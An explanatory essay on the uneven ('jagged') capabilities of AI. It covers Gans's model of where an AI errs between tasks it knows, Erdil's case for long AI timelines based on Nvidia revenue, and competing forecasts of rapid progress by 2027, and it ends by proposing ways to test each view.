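Even a capable system is hard to use if nobody knows where it will fail. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, analyses this problem in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. He represents tasks as points on a line. The AI has the right answer at some randomly scattered points and must estimate the answers in between.

If a task lies at distance *a* from the nearest known point on one side and *b* from the nearest on the other, the expected squared error is

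$$\frac{ab}{a+b}$$

The error is zero at each known point and largest halfway between two neighboring ones. Its average over the gap between them is one sixth of the gap's length.

Users encounter the long gaps in an AI's abilities more than the average gap suggests. Gans compares the AI to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres, where the long spans are dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the distance on the long ones, so the average they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A person who considers an average over 6 metres unsafe should stay off the bridge, even though the 5-metre average looks acceptable.

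The effect is even larger when the points are scattered randomly. If the average gap has length *L*, a random task falls in a gap of average length 2*L*, so the average error is *L*/3, twice the average error in a gap of length *L*. Let *q* be the error at which using the AI is no better than not using it, which is low when mistakes are harmful or hard to check. A user who can't see the gaps should use the AI only if *q* is at least *L*/3.

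Suppose *L* is 1 and *q* is 0.25. The average error of 0.33 is too high, so this user should not use the AI. But the error never exceeds 0.25 in gaps shorter than 1, which contain about 26% of all tasks. A user who could identify these gaps would benefit from using the AI on those tasks, and on others close to known points. A reliable signal of uncertainty could make an AI useful without any improvement in its answers. Models rarely gave such signals on Humanity's Last Exam.

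Users can also learn from experience where a system is reliable, but Gans shows that this is slow when tasks differ in many ways. The model implies that AI use can lag behind AI ability, then rise quickly when the average error falls below the threshold or users learn where the system is unreliable.

Gans also concludes that scaling makes AI better without making it less jagged. Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but people still spend 80% of the crossing on the longer ones. This result follows from his assumption that new knowledge arrives evenly. Developers who look for the longest spans and train on the tasks within them would make the profile smoother, so the model can't show whether unevenness will last.

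### Will unevenness delay general AI?

*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, April 2025) presents the most detailed argument for a long delay. Erdil gave a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work, with a 30% chance of it happening within ten. Much of his argument concerns which trend to extrapolate. He estimated that the world pays about $20 trillion a year for work that people can do from home. If the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, kept growing at its past percentage rate, it would reach that figure in seven or eight years. He expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000.

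He also expected AI's speed advantage to shrink as it took on harder work. By his estimates, computers were billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than 10 times faster at online research with an AI agent. He attributed this to Moravec's paradox. In terms of Amdahl's law, *s* rises but *k* falls for each new task. Automating all remote work would then need about as much computing as the brains of the people who do it, and he expected the world to have that much in about 20 years.

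Erdil does not assume that today's particular weaknesses will last. A month earlier, in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), he had criticised economists for making that assumption. The computer scientist Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do did not mention programming, mathematics or answering questions about a text. For tasks AI can't yet do at all, Erdil preferred to estimate how much computing it would take to discover algorithms as good as the brain's. This method gave him a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, which he considered too low because developers can make up for worse algorithms with more computing.

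The slowdown he expected has not begun. Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026) that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had reached $115.8 billion. That is about $463 billion a year, and doubling annually would bring annual revenue to $20 trillion in early 2032. The $20 trillion threshold may also be too high, because it assumes AI will cost as much as the workers it replaces.

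Several more years of doubling would therefore count strongly against Erdil's long timeline. A sharp rise in AI revenue per chip would too, if it came before AI had automated much of the economy. In 2025, that revenue was about $10,000 a year for each top chip, and it had not grown since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 despite much better models.

Others expect unevenness to persist without holding AI back much. Mollick comes close to this view, since he thinks AI is already changing work despite obvious gaps and that a little human help can often fill them. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, expect AI's impact to become even more unevenly spread across the economy. Their benchmark leaves out industries such as government and real estate and focuses on areas where they think better models matter most, including chip design, cybersecurity and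 AI research itself. On this reasoning, it doesn't matter if a model is weak at work nobody would pay it to do.

This view would be in doubt if AI did most of the tasks in those favoured fields but their output barely rose. The finding that AI increased coding activity far more than it increased software releases is an early sign of this. The prediction that the unevenness will persist would also be wrong if a single model soon met Epoch's standard on both open-ended and well-defined tasks.

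The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects the remaining gaps to close quickly. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the forecasters thought AI that could replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slowed progress substantially. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Before this update, even the forecaster with the earliest prediction gave only even odds that AI able to replace the best human researchers would arrive before 2029. The main evidence for the change was an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research.

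Unevenness can be a reason to forecast rapid progress. Coding is one of AI's greatest strengths, so AI may become superhuman at AI research before it can do most other jobs, and then help to build successors without the same weaknesses. Erdil doubts this because a researcher's job is as messy as other remote work, and because testing better ideas still requires chips and data. He gave about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months in the next decade without much growth in computing power.

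The forecast for 2027 will be the easiest to check. If there has been no deliberate slowdown by the end of that year and people still choose which experiments to run and catch the mistakes in them, the forecast was too early. Applying Cotra's test directly would require a company to fire its researchers, but a laboratory could approximate it by letting agents run some projects from start to finish and comparing the results with those of projects that people direct. If agents write more and more of the code but their own projects still fall far short of the ones people direct, AI's strength in coding is not closing the gap in judgment.
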